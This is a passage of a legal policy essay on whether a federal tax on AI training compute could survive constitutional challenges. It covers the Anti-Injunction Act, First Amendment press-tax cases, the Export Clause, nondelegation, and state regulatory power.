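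The commerce power is harder to rely on in a reconciliation bill, though. Findings about interstate commerce have no effect on the budget, so a senator could object to them under the Byrd rule. A drafter might therefore have to leave out the words that would save the register if a later Congress cut the tax to zero. The drafter could avoid this by limiting the tax itself to training in or affecting interstate commerce, because that wording helps determine who owes money.

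A tax also delays lawsuits against it, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally makes taxpayers pay before they can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *CIC Services v. Commissioner* explains that this delay protects federal revenue.

The rules attached to a tax get less protection from lawsuits than the tax itself. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the IRS had issued a notice requiring taxpayers and their advisers to report certain small insurance arrangements it suspected were tax shelters. CIC, an adviser, sued before complying and argued that the agency had skipped the required public comment process. The government answered that the suit would prevent it from collecting the tax penalties for failing to report.

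The justices unanimously let CIC's suit proceed. The central point, according to Willamette Law Online's case summary, *CIC Services, LLC v. IRS* (2021), is that a reporting requirement is not a tax, even if the information will help officials collect one later. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) stresses that breaking the reporting rule could also lead to criminal punishment. Without an early suit, CIC would have had to commit a crime to get its case heard.

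An AI developer could therefore probably challenge a logging rule backed by prison terms as soon as the rule applied to it, but probably could not challenge the excise that early. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Act still ordinarily bars early suits against regulatory taxes, according to Courthouse News. Even the suit against the logging rule might not go ahead, because the developer would be the taxpayer, and the Federalist Society notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the result might be different for a taxpayer than for an adviser.

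A developer that wanted to test the redrafted excise quickly could train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, pay $1.25 million and claim a refund. If the tax office did not answer, the developer could sue after six months. At the rental price used earlier, the run's computing would cost about $150 million, so few companies would do it just to bring a lawsuit.

### Special taxes on speech

The First Amendment limits taxes that single out the press. The leading case is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only eleven publishers owed anything, and the *Star Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total.

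The Supreme Court struck down the tax without finding that Minnesota had meant to censor anyone. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that a government can threaten the press with a special tax much more easily than with one that every business pays. The exemption added to the problem because it left a few large newspapers paying nearly all of the tax.

A compute excise has some of the same features, since it would tax an input and its threshold would leave a handful of companies paying. The comparison matters only if those companies are doing something the First Amendment protects, which is unsettled. Developers can point to appeals court decisions treating computer code as speech, and can argue that choosing training data and shaping a model's answers are editorial decisions. The government can answer that training is a manufacturing process. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined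 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling came early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death and did not concern training.

Even if training is protected, Congress would have a reasonable defense. The excise would cover models that predict weather or design proteins as well as those that generate text, and the amount would not depend on the content of a model's output. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Court allowed Arkansas to tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was broad and did not depend on content. Wyden's data center tax would be even easier to defend, since it falls on all kinds of computing. A token tax would be harder to defend, because many of the tokens are the words a customer reads.

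Exemptions from the levy can also raise First Amendment problems. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Court struck down a magazine tax that exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals, because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable. A research exemption for compute would meet the same objection if officials granted it according to a model's opinions. The redrafted exemption avoids this objection because it depends on commercial use.

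Reporting rules can also raise free speech questions. A rule that makes a developer give its views on controversial risks is easier to challenge than one that requires only a factual log of chips and hours. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

### Chips and models sold abroad

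The Export Clause forbids any federal tax or duty on articles exported from a state, and the Court has applied it strictly. In *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), it barred a federal tax on a sale of baseballs and bats bound for Venezuela because the sale was a step in exporting them.

Because the Constitution bars taxes on exports, Congress would have to exempt chips sold for export from the redrafted act's small excise on large chip orders. It could still require an order form for those chips under its power over foreign commerce, which it already uses to control chip exports. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and lawyers quickly questioned whether that was an export tax.

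The training excise is safer, even for a developer that sells only to foreign customers. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made to fill export orders, because every maker owed the tax wherever the cheese went. Taxes on tokens or cloud computing sold abroad are less certain to survive, because a court would first have to decide whether such a service is an "article".

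### Who sets the rate

If Congress wants officials to adjust a compute levy as chips and training methods improve, it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. This rule against delegating legislative power is weak in practice. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), points out that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935.

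The case discussed there, the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), is the most useful one for a levy. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress never set a rate, so each quarter the commission divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. The resulting rate was 25.2% at the start of 2022. The challengers argued that the payments were taxes and that Congress must specify a number for any tax, such as a rate or a cap.

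Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected a special rule for taxes, so it did not matter whether the charge was a tax or a fee. Congress had told the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount, and she read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. She compared it to asking a friend to order enough food for five people, which would not permit ordering 500 pizzas. She added that a numerical cap might not limit anything, since Congress could set it at $5 trillion.

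Congress could use the same method for AI. Suppose it told the Treasury to collect enough to fund a $100 million evaluation office, and officials expected 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of taxable training in a year. That is 400 units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rate would be $250,000 a unit. An instruction to set "whatever rate keeps AI safe" would be much more vulnerable, because it gives officials neither a budget nor a limit. The three dissenting justices would have required a rate or a cap, so putting the number in the statute, as the redrafted act does, is still the safest choice.

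Kagan also approved the commission's use of a private company to prepare the figures, because the commission had the final say. A compute office could likewise hire private auditors to estimate developers' FLOP, as long as officials made the final decision.

If Congress wants the president or an agency to have the power to tax, it must say so explicitly. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned tariffs that the president had imposed on goods from nearly every country under an emergency law that let him "regulate" imports. Six Supreme Court justices held that this power did not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that taxes can serve regulatory ends, but a power to regulate does not therefore include a power to tax. He gave the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it.

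A general power to regulate AI companies would not let a president create a compute levy by executive order. A new AI regulator could charge one only if Congress clearly gave it that power. Three of the six justices would have required especially clear authority for a power of such economic importance, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

Roberts did not decide whether Congress itself may impose a charge under the commerce power, so a charge that fails as a tax might still be valid under that power. Congress could, for example, rewrite the model act's tenfold rate as a fine for breaking a valid safety rule.

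### What the states can do

A state needs none of these arguments to require a safety test or ban a large training run, because it has the police power. But its laws affect only part of the industry, and a developer can move a run to another state.

States face limits too. The First Amendment applies to them, as Minnesota found, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, and it may tax an interstate business only on a fair share of activity connected with the state. If a developer performed 40% of a run's operations in Virginia and 60% in Texas, Virginia could tax roughly the 40% performed there. A per-FLOP tax makes that division fairly simple. A state token tax might conflict with the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce.

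A state has more freedom when it regulates sales to its own residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By analogy, California might be able to ban the sale of a model whose developer had skipped a safety test, wherever it was trained. The federal government may object to such a ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
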